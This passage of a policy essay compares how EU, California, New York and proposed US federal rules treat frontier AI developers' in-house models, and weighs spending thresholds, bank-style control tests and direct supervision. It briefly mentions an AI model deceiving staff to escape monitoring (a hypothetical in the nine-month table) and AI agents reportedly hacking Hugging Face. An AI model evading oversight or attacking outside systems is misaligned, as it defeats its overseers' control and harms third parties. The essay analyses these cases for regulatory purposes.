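| | Does in-house use count? | What if the system changes? | What does the regulator see? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and code | Probably, but lawyers can argue either way | The company reassesses when it considers the change material | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; details once a model is on the market | In force; the European Commission has been able to fine model suppliers since 2 August 2026 |
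| California SB 53 | Yes | Summaries every three months; the company decides which changes matter | Confidential summaries and incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for models with a link to New York | As in California | As in California, plus a register of developers | Amended in March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Federal evaluation bill | Only for requests for information | Yearly updates to Congress | Code, data and weights, if it asks | Not law; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress acts |

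The federal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, whether or not they had released anything. But its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as release "outside the custody of the developer". A company that never released its model could ignore the request without being affected by the ban.

The state laws are clearer. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, and a developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys it. Separate provisions require a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal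 use.

Kwon and Casper complain that neither state defines the "extensive" internal use that triggers these duties. The complaint is fair but a little overstated, because the word appears only in the clause about reviewing risks before deciding to use a model widely. The duty to send summaries does not depend on extensive use.

Redrafting the rules is harder when the problem is that systems keep changing. Customers dislike sudden changes, so a model on sale tends to come in stable versions. Inside the company, engineers can retrain a model on private data every day, connect it to new tools and make several variants. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January and then changes a little each day in February. By March it may be able to do much more than the assessment suggested, although no single change seemed important. The EU code tries to deal with this by making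 certain events, such as access to additional tools, a reason to reassess, but the company still judges whether the change was material.

A regulator can learn about a model on sale from the users, journalists, researchers and competitors who pay attention to it, but an in-house model gets no such attention. California and New York ask for summaries but not the test results behind them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is mostly right, although SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that lied in a summary would be breaking the law.

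Whistleblowers are therefore important, and both states have weakened their position. New York dropped its whistleblower protections altogether. An analysis for the California Assembly lists late changes to SB 53 that removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The surviving protections cover employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who noticed something alarming might not qualify. This helps explain the title of Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

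New York also gave up a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments. In return, the state got a register of large developers and an office that can write further rules, which California's agency cannot do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, reports that both states considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the requirement amid industry opposition. This is fairly good evidence of the companies' influence, but the industry does not always win, as Illinois has since passed a law that kept the requirement.

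Supporters of these laws never expected them to be enough. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) present SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules, with companies designing their own precautions and public bodies checking their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable defence of a first law, but it means the checking has to follow, and Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

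### Does the EU Act cover in-house use?

The EU's powers over general-purpose models are now enforceable, but the AI Act can be read as either covering or excluding models that developers use in-house. In a legal memorandum in December 2025, Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, concluded that the Act covers most in-house use. Even so, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, calls this "an open question".

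The wide reading starts from the phrase "putting into service". The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, and it defines this to include supplying a system for one's "own use". A developer that gives its Paris staff a new in-house research assistant seems to fit. The Act also applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system professionally, and to foreign companies if somebody uses their system's output in the EU. So a company that kept the assistant in California and sent its results to Paris might still come under the Act.

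The narrow reading depends on the difference between a system and a model. A system is a model together with the tools and connections that let it do things. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service, but to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. The duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks apply to models. So a developer could argue that it has no duties yet for its best model because it has never placed that model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this argument because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

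Pistillo's reply relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation. It says that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. A model that does research in-house needs access to code and computers, so it will nearly always be part of a system. The European Commission's guidelines also support the reply, because their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes.

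However, a sentence in the same recital, which Pistillo puts in a footnote, favours the companies. Under it, the duties for models do not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would surely say that its research assistant was convenient but not essential. A regulator could answer that the company's next product would not exist without it, an argument that gets stronger as the AI does more of the research.

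The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow because the Act treats "product-oriented" research separately. To explain the difference, Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and counts improving a production process as product research. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it would be exempt, but a system that made the company's training runs more efficient would not.

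Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and scientific research under EU data protection law includes technological development and privately funded work. A discovery about how models learn could also start as pure science and become part of a product within months.

For an assistant that many employees in the EU rely on, the wide reading seems better, though no court appears to have ruled on the question. Kwon and Casper agree, but they cite Pistillo's memorandum, so their agreement adds little support. They also say that in-house models need no detailed report, because the code requires one only when a company places a model on the market. But if those models count as placed on the market under Recital 97, they should need the report too. A company could avoid the question by keeping both the model and its results out of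 the EU.

On either reading, the Act mostly does not cover training itself, because it does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service.

### Nine months in-house

Suppose a large American developer finishes training a very capable model in December 2026. From January to September 2027 its staff in California, New York and Paris use the model to speed up their research, and nobody outside the company has access. In October the company sells a smaller model that it trained separately with the large one's help. If the laws stay as they are, its duties would be roughly these:

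| Month and event | California | New York | EU, on the wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: staff start using the large model | Follow its published framework | The same; also register, name certain owners and pay a fee | Assess and reduce large-scale risks |
| February: engineers retrain it on the company's code | Nothing new, unless its own framework says so | As in California | Reassess if the company considers the change material |
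| March: routine work | First confidential summary | First confidential summary | Nothing new |
| April: the model gets permission to start training runs | Nothing new, unless its own framework says so | As in California | Reassess if the new access is material |
| May: the model deceives staff to escape monitoring | Report within 15 days, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition | Report if a serious incident follows |
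| June: routine work | Second summary | Second summary | Nothing new |
| July: a thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | No incident report | No incident report | Report a serious security breach within five days |
| August: routine work | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| September: last month of purely in-house use | Third summary | Third summary | Nothing new |
| October: the smaller model goes on sale | Public report, if this model is itself above the computing threshold | As in California | Documentation; risk duties above a lower threshold |

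On the narrow reading of the EU Act, the last column would be empty until October. The federal bill, if Congress revived and passed it, would let officials ask for the large model's code and weights at any time. Its ban on deployment would matter only in October, and only if the smaller model was advanced enough for the bill to cover it.

Developers might also submit the summaries less often than the table suggests. The statute lets a developer specify "another reasonable schedule" if it notifies Cal OES in writing, and Cal OES repeats this rule on the web page where developers submit the summaries, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A developer could try to argue that one summary in September was reasonable. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closes this loophole by requiring the regulator to agree to a different schedule.

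Both states count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If someone stole a developer's most capable model and no one was killed or injured, the developer would not have to report the theft to either state's AI office, although a publicly traded developer would probably have to tell its shareholders.

There might be no public report in October either. New York's original law covered smaller models made through "knowledge distillation", which means training a small model on a large model's output, but the March amendments removed this provision. If the smaller model is below the states' computing threshold, neither state requires the company to publish anything about it. Only confidential summaries would cover the large model's nine months of work, unless the company chose to describe that work publicly.

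An investor has no duties in any of these months. New York comes closest to imposing one by requiring disclosure of certain beneficial owners (the people or companies that ultimately own the developer), but that duty falls on the developer. Both states apply their main duties to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, counting the revenue of any company that controls the developer. Amazon's revenue would probably not count toward Anthropic's total, because Amazon has no vote at Anthropic.

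A backer could even use the large model in June without changing the table much, because the states' definition of "deploy" excludes access given to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate a model. If the company's cloud provider sent engineers to test the model and adapt it to the provider's chips, no public report would be due. FTC staff found that cloud providers and developers do work together this way.

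California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have gone further by making operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were. A cloud company that had invested in a developer would have had duties as its supplier, but still not as its investor. According to CSIS, even the EU legislators who wanted the strictest rules never considered duties for computing providers.

Teichmann argues that an organisation's duties should grow with its control over a system, and divides the industry into model suppliers, companies that adapt models, companies that build them into products, and deployers. An investor who could veto releases would have considerable control but would not fit any of these categories.

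### The case for regulating uses

Many people think that lawmakers should leave development alone and regulate what people do with AI. A House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats favoured this in December 2024 (Center Forward, 2026). It wanted each sector to have its own rules, such as rules for doctors on using AI to advise and treat patients. Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) starts from the same preference for applying existing laws within each industry.

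Supporters of regulating how AI is used, rather than how it is developed, have a strong case. A model on a server harms nobody until somebody uses it, and the same model can help a chemist find a drug or a criminal make a poison. A law on uses can forbid the poison and still allow the drug, whereas a law that delays the model delays both.

Uses of AI are also easier to see than training runs. A patient knows which hospital treated her, and a rejected job applicant knows which company to complain about. Medical and employment regulators already understand these organisations, and courts have long experience of deciding who caused an injury. An official who inspected training runs would need rare skills and would often be judging harms that might never happen.

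Rules on development would also burden research, much of which consists of small changes. If every retrained version needed a formal assessment, a researcher who made ten versions in a week might spend the next week on paperwork. Safety research would suffer too, since it often needs models without the usual restrictions. Kwon and Casper themselves accept that a badly drawn line could discourage useful experiments. Lorica asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would apply to a coding tool that improved a training program, and doubts that anyone could enforce such a ban without a clear definition. Developers also have good reason to be careful without such rules, because a model that goes wrong in-house will probably damage the company's own systems first.

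This argument is convincing against making developers ask permission for every experiment, but less so as a reason to wait until a product is sold before applying rules. Doing research with a model is a way of using it, so a law on uses could list AI research alongside hiring and medicine. Kwon and Casper similarly suggest that duties could start when a company relies on a system for important work or gives it access to sensitive computers, whatever the company calls the activity. They admit that regulators would find this hard to verify. A limit on the total computing power a model uses in-house would be easier to check, but it would catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

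The argument from visibility fails when a developer uses a model in-house, because there are no patients or job applicants to complain. At least one incident in 2026 involved an unreleased model, and Lorica's account of it is based on the developer's own description.

The cost of compliance depends on the rule. Three summaries in nine months are a small expense for a company with revenue above $500 million, but continuous records of every change would cost much more. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, would still require developers to watch for unauthorised activity by their AI agents and report serious incidents with internal models. He also likes the idea of giving independent evaluators access to those models. A law that applied only from the point of sale would require none of this, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

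The evidence for rules on development has a weakness. Kwon and Casper show that the legal texts have gaps, but not that these gaps have allowed any harm or that a company has kept a model in-house to avoid a duty. They expect that companies may keep their most capable systems internal, where oversight is weakest, but companies also need revenue, and Anthropic has enormous costs. A developer could earn revenue from a smaller model and keep the large one for itself, as in the example. But the AI that affects most people is a product that an employer, bank or hospital has bought, and rules on in-house research would do little to protect them from it.

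California may soon go much further than asking for summaries. On 7 December 2026 legislators introduced two bills on frontier developers, AB 1 and SB 27. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27 would restrict in-house use directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the largest developers could not use a new model to automate frontier AI research until a set period had passed since its weights last changed. During that period they could still test the model, use it for safety and security, and sell it to customers.

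This would reverse the order that product law assumes, because the public could use a model before the developer's own researchers could. Lorica had already criticised a similar idea in November, arguing that public use may not reveal what happens when a model gets access to a laboratory's research tools. In the example, the delay would have prevented at least some of the nine months of in-house research, but it would not have made the large model easier for outsiders to inspect.

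Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. If Congress passed it in that form, California could lose SB 27 and perhaps also the duties it already imposes on in-house use.

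## Making the company the subject of regulation

SB 27's waiting period would restart whenever a developer changed a model's weights, so California would need a rule about which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in July 2025 that lawmakers could avoid many such questions by regulating the company instead of the model. Under entity-based regulation, duties apply to a company that meets a stated criterion, such as a certain level of yearly spending on AI research, and can cover anything risky that the company does. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office. He now works at OpenAI, according to Singer and colleagues, and the proposal would regulate that company.

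### Why training compute is a weakening guide

Many AI laws identify the most advanced models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. This measure is useful because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out, developers can estimate it before they start training and outsiders can verify it. Models with more training compute have also tended to be more capable.

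Ball and Ramakrishnan think the link between training compute and capability is weakening. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It beat other leading models in mathematics and coding, and did better still when given more computing power to answer a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models in those subjects, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in California's vetoed SB 1047. Google, DeepSeek and others soon built similar models. A threshold for training compute does not count the computing power that such models use when they answer.

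Training compute is also getting harder to define. Developers used to spend about 99 per cent of it on the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers thought that later stages used 10 to 20 per cent. Some of that later training relies on text that other models generate, and it is unclear whether the compute used to generate it should count. It is also unclear how to count a training run that crashes and restarts, or a model that keeps learning after its release. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), settles part of this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original run, but it does not mention generated text or failed runs.

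All this is good evidence that a compute threshold will miss some capable models, but it is a weaker argument for counting dollars, because spending is an indirect measure too. Bullock and colleagues describe compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warn that definitions built this way can drift from their purpose. Research spending is arguably even further from risk, since a company can waste it. But a trigger only has to identify the companies that officials should question, not the models that are dangerous, and a company that spends billions of dollars on frontier research is an obvious candidate. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of using dangerous abilities as the trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

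### Why the company matters

Some risks do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a powerful AI agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's information. A developer might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. A foreign government could steal a secret training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's monitoring, without touching a model.

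These cases are hypothetical, and a careful rule on models could deal with some of them, for instance by treating a team of models as one system. But rules about vetting employees or guarding research secrets fit much more naturally into a law about the company than into one about models.

Companies also change more slowly than models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update their models' weights almost every week. The list of leading developers has hardly changed by comparison, although OpenAI has reorganised, SpaceX has bought xAI and Anthropic has gone public. A spending trigger would probably have covered all three developers before and after these changes, which supports the case for regulating the company. For xAI, though, a regulator would have had to work out how the duties applied to a company that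 also builds rockets.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's remaining premise is that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because developers keep running and changing their systems while attackers look for weaknesses. A manufacturer's later actions do not usually make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, so American law attaches its main duties to each drug. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so many of the rules apply to the bank as a whole and depend on its size. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses relied on one AI system, a single flaw could cause failures across the economy.

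The comparison works well for a chatbot that a developer runs on its own computers, but less well for open-weight models. Once DeepSeek has published a model's weights, it can't make other people's copies safer or more dangerous, so those copies are more like the drug. A rule on companies could still cover how DeepSeek decides what to publish.

### The trigger and the duties

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute. It would cover any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing or training advanced general-purpose models, or that plans to spend that much in the current year. They give the figure only as an illustration. Including planned spending is useful because it would cover a new company that had raised several billion dollars but not yet trained anything.

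The trigger determines which companies have duties, but not what those duties are. They could be as light as publishing safety test results or as heavy as the constant inspection of a nuclear power plant. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose, and say they might disagree with each other. The intermediate options they mention include outside auditors for especially risky decisions and a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

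Regulating the company can also make the duties simpler. Under SB 53, releasing a "substantially modified" model requires a new public report, so somebody has to decide when a modification is substantial. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, a developer might have to report regularly on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and disclose any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether or not the result counted as a new model. Deciding what is "major" would still be difficult, but officials would no longer have to argue about whether a modified model counts as a new one.

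A law can combine a trigger based on models with duties that apply to the whole company. California's SB 53 largely does this already, because the framework it requires covers the developer's governance and security as well as its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of combination a sensible intermediate step. Their proposal therefore differs from SB 53 mainly in which companies it would cover.

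### The thresholds today

The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for it, but California, New York and Illinois all use it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

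American proposals have also started to count spending. Ball's draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), would require developers to publish a safety framework once they had spent $1 billion on frontier research over 36 months. That averages $333 million a year, a third of the figure in the paper with Ramakrishnan. The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored in July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), has similar spending tiers. But they apply only to companies that have already started training a model above 10^26 FLOP (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

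| Rule | Condition for the model | Condition for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | For the main duties, revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | In force |
| New York and Illinois laws | As in California | Much as in California | Enacted; New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
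| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months, $1 billion in AI spending and $50 million in revenue; further duties at $10 billion and $5 billion | Not law |
| Ball's draft statute | None | $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, including affiliates | Proposal |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | Over $1 billion in AI spending in one year | Proposal |

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count the new version among three serious federal bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws.

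### Five invented bodies

Suppose that the following five bodies all do business in both California and the EU:

- **Alder** is a large developer. It spends $12 billion a year on AI research, has $20 billion in revenue, and has trained a model with 5×10^26 FLOP.
- **Birch** spends $2 billion a year and has $900 million in revenue, but has never trained a model above 6×10^25 FLOP.
- **Cedar** splits $1.6 billion of yearly research spending equally between two subsidiaries. Each has $300 million in revenue, and one has trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP.
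- **Dale** is a small laboratory with $5 million in revenue. It has one very capable model, which it made with only 8×10^24 FLOP by training it on a larger model's output.
- **Elm** is an investor with 27 per cent of Alder's voting shares and an exclusive contract to supply Alder's computing power. It trains no models.

| | Over $1 billion a year in research spending | EU: above 10^25 FLOP | SB 53's main duties: above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue |
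|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | Yes | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | No |
| Cedar | Not on the sample wording; yes if the law adds up the subsidiaries' spending | Yes | Yes, because the law adds up their revenue |
| Dale | No | Only if the European Commission designates it | No |
| Elm | No | No | No |

Birch is the best test of Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. It may have wasted its money, or it may have found a way to build powerful models with little training compute. California's law would not help officials find out which, but a spending trigger would let them ask. The July text of the FRONTIER Act borrows the spending figures but would not cover Birch either, however much it spent, because none of Birch's models has passed 10^26 FLOP. The bill therefore loses one of the main benefits of using spending figures.

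Dale escapes all the automatic thresholds. The Commission could still bring Dale's model under the EU's stricter rules, because the AI Act lets it consider test results, training data and the number of users as well as compute. This makes the EU's approach more flexible, but officials would first have to notice Dale.

Elm has no duties under any of the three, although it might affect Alder's next training run more than anyone at Birch could. SB 53 does not specify how large a stake makes an investor an "affiliate" whose revenue is added to the developer's. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's reading of the statute, says affiliates could include major investors. If so, Elm could bring a start-up under the main duties by buying a large enough stake in it, and still have no duties itself.

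Many real backers would still face some regulation. Amazon and Google train their own models and spend heavily on research, so a spending trigger would probably cover them as developers. But their duties would apply to their own work and would not necessarily extend to what they can make Anthropic do.

### Splitting a company to escape

Cedar avoids the sample trigger by splitting its research between two subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this tactic before. Labour law can treat several companies as one employer, bankruptcy courts can combine the assets of related companies, and bank regulators ask whether companies are under common control. A statute with a similar test would count Cedar's spending as a single total and so cover the company.

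Toner and Fist, who ran a series of workshops on regulating frontier AI, give a less encouraging example. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so many people break large payments into smaller ones. But there are millions of bank customers and only a handful of leading developers, so a regulator would have a much better chance of noticing if a developer tried something similar.

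Rules that apply to companies still have to be drafted correctly. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliates but apparently not their training compute. If one Cedar subsidiary trained a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and the other improved it with 3×10^25, the total would exceed the threshold. But Cedar's lawyers could argue that neither subsidiary was a frontier developer, because the statute applies the threshold to the computing power each "person" used.

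The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a different weakness. It defines an affiliate as an entity that, "through an intermediary", controls another entity, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. Read literally, this could leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court might well reject such an odd reading, but a developer could spend years arguing about it first.

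Tests of common control do not help when the companies have different owners. A developer near the $1 billion threshold could ask an independent cloud provider to pay for some of its research in return for a share of later revenue. The spending would then appear in the provider's accounts. To include it, the law would also have to count money that others spend on the developer's behalf.

### Cheap models and rising budgets

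The objection that a small company could build something dangerous is harder to answer. In his paper on private governance, Ball estimates that any given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper each year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion now would cost about $10 million in two years, which a laboratory like Dale could easily afford. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they "do not have any very good answer" for risky systems behind the frontier. They suggest a separate set of rules if only a few smaller companies can build such systems, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if many can. They still think the leading developers would need special rules, because new abilities are likely to appear at those companies first.

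One partial answer is to keep a compute threshold for particular kinds of model. Biden's executive order, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of its general threshold. A similar rule could cover a small biology laboratory that would never come close to a $1 billion threshold. It would have the usual weaknesses of compute thresholds, but without it there may be nothing to trigger regulation of such a laboratory.

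A fixed dollar threshold has the opposite problem among larger companies. As research budgets grow, more companies will spend $1 billion, including some far behind the leaders. The July text of the FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting a Commerce Department official raise the spending and compute thresholds, with a review at least every two years. The official could not lower them, so Congress would have to act if dangerous models became cheap to develop. California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

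Lawmakers could instead set the threshold relative to the industry, for example at a tenth of what the largest developer spends, so that it would adjust automatically as spending at the frontier changes. However, a company would not know whether it was above the threshold until it knew the largest developer's budget, and California's review is supposed to favour definitions that companies can apply to themselves in advance.

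Google does many things besides frontier research, so a spending threshold needs a rule for which salaries and data centres count. Ball's draft statute counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research under ordinary accounting rules. The FRONTIER Act includes spending that a company spreads over several years in its accounts, which makes it harder to hide costs by recording them as long-term investments. It also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company just below the threshold would have a small incentive to cut both.

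### Whether it helps the incumbents

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a high spending threshold would avoid the danger Stigler described, because start-ups would be exempt until they could afford to comply. If the duties cost $20 million a year, a company just above the threshold would pay at most 2 per cent of its research budget. Alder would pay less than 0.2 per cent of its own, so it would still have a modest advantage.

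Compute thresholds look worse on this point. Epoch AI, a research group whose projections Maldonado cites, expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. SB 53's revenue condition would exempt many smaller developers from its main duties, but they would still have to publish basic reports on their models and report critical safety incidents. The Great American AI Act goes further by adding a revenue threshold for frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

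David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made the same complaint in October 2026 about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He added that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Although Sacks is generally sceptical of new rules, this is close to an argument for entity-based regulation.

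A high spending threshold would not remove every advantage large developers have. A company spending $900 million might stop growing to stay below the threshold, or sell itself to a larger developer that already had a compliance department. Ball also expects the leading companies' practices to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. If regulators made those practices the official standard, a newcomer that reached the threshold would have to follow rules that suited its competitors.

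### Using bank law to reach backers

Ball and Ramakrishnan cite American banking law to show how regulators can catch companies that split themselves up. The same law offers a way to reach investors like Elm, because it regulates companies that control banks as well as the banks themselves.

Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company controls a bank if it has at least 25 per cent of any class of voting shares or controls the election of most of its directors. The Federal Reserve can also find, after a hearing, that a company has a "controlling influence" over a bank's management or policies. Ball's draft statute defines control in almost the same way, but uses the definition only to add up spending and users. Elm's 27 per cent would make it an affiliate of Alder, but the duties would still fall on Alder alone.

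The Federal Reserve adopted a rule in 2020 that sets out when it presumes that an investor has a controlling influence over a bank. One case is an investor that holds a third of the bank's total equity, even if the shares have no votes. Another is an investor that has 5 per cent of the votes and either accounts for a tenth or more of the bank's yearly revenue or expenses or has a contractual right to restrict important decisions. The more votes an investor has, the less business it can do with the bank before the presumption applies.

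Elm would meet the basic test because it has more than 25 per cent of Alder's votes. If it sold shares until it had 20 per cent, it would probably still meet the test through its cloud contract, since computing is one of a developer's largest expenses. Elm would have to give up much of its actual influence to escape the test, rather than just sell a few shares as it could under a simple ownership threshold.

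Amazon and Google would be harder to cover. Anthropic's minimum payments, spread evenly over the years remaining when it went public, come to about $12 billion a year to Amazon and $18 billion a year to Google. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, those are roughly 17 and 26 per cent of Anthropic's operating expenses, well above the 10 per cent threshold used in banking. But both companies' shares are non-voting and each owns less than a third of Anthropic, so neither presumption of control would apply. The law also presumes that an investor with less than 5 per cent of the votes does not have control.

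An AI law would therefore need to change the bank tests before using them. It could drop the minimum number of votes for any investor that also supplies a large part of a developer's computing power or handles a large part of its sales. It could also treat a veto over training or release as control, whatever the size of the stake. On the figures above, these changes would cover Amazon and Google. They would still exclude a company that only sells chips, which is probably right, because such a company no more controls a developer than an electricity supplier controls a bank.

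Such suppliers could have separate duties. Toner and Fist suggest that providers of very large amounts of computing power should check who their customers are and how they plan to use it. SB 1047 contained a similar duty and, according to CSIS, also placed obligations on auditors. But Toner and Fist warn that heavy burdens on large data centres could push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which officials would find much harder to monitor.

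Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when a company is found to control a developer. A company that wants to control a bank needs approval first, and the Federal Reserve then supervises it and limits its other businesses. An AI law could use the same definition of control but impose much lighter duties. A controlling backer might have to give the regulator its contracts with the developer, report any use of a veto over training or release, and share responsibility if it pressed the developer to break a safety rule.

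Even light duties would change how investors behave. Bank investors often keep their stakes just below a threshold and promise in writing to stay passive. If AI backers did the same, developers would become more independent without a regulator ordering it. Developers might also find it harder to raise money, because some investors want a say in return for billions of dollars. Anthropic raised huge sums from Amazon and Google without giving them votes, which suggests that developers may still be able to raise enough, although both investors also gained a very large customer for their computing services.

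Congress wrote a general definition of control into bank law, so officials do not need to know in advance who controls every bank. The Federal Reserve applies the definition to particular investors after examining their shares, contracts and business ties. An AI regulator with the same power could require Elm and Alder to produce their cloud contract, which an outside auditor would probably never see.

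## Supervising developers directly

The Federal Reserve assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest American banking groups, and in 2014 each of the eight most important had 15 to 20 dedicated examiners. Several proposals would put frontier developers under similar supervision. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators in, although no law required it.

### What supervision adds to approval

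Supervision is ongoing. The authority can ask a company for information whenever it has a reason to, and can tell the company to change what it is doing. A one-time approval settles a single question, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. American nuclear plants are subject to both, since the operator needs a licence and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at the plant.

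Approval works well for things that stay the same after an official reviews them, but a developer's in-house models keep changing. Supervision costs much more than approval because it requires paying experts to follow a single company all year. It is affordable to supervise five to ten frontier developers this way, but not every company that uses AI.

A good supervisory tool can uncover decisions a developer would rather keep to itself, since developers readily report their successes. OpenAI seems to have made such a decision in 2026. In July its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, the largest platform for open AI models. Görgen, citing the New York Times, writes that employees had warned management months earlier that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during testing. Management replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Duball (2026), in *White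 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing.

The public learned of the warnings from a newspaper at the end of September. The account may leave out management's side, but a supervisor would want to hear, before the hack, about a choice between a launch date and closer monitoring.

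### Registration

The lightest tool is a register of advanced models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, returns to a proposal she made in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. A developer would have to register one of the most advanced models with a country's government before deploying it there. The developer would have to disclose the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the tests the developer had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks, but would not have to meet any standard.

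Only the government would see these disclosures, and it could penalise a developer for lying or leaving things out. The original proposal set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Hadfield explains that the threshold marked the point where officials could no longer see what was going on, and was not an estimate of where the danger began.

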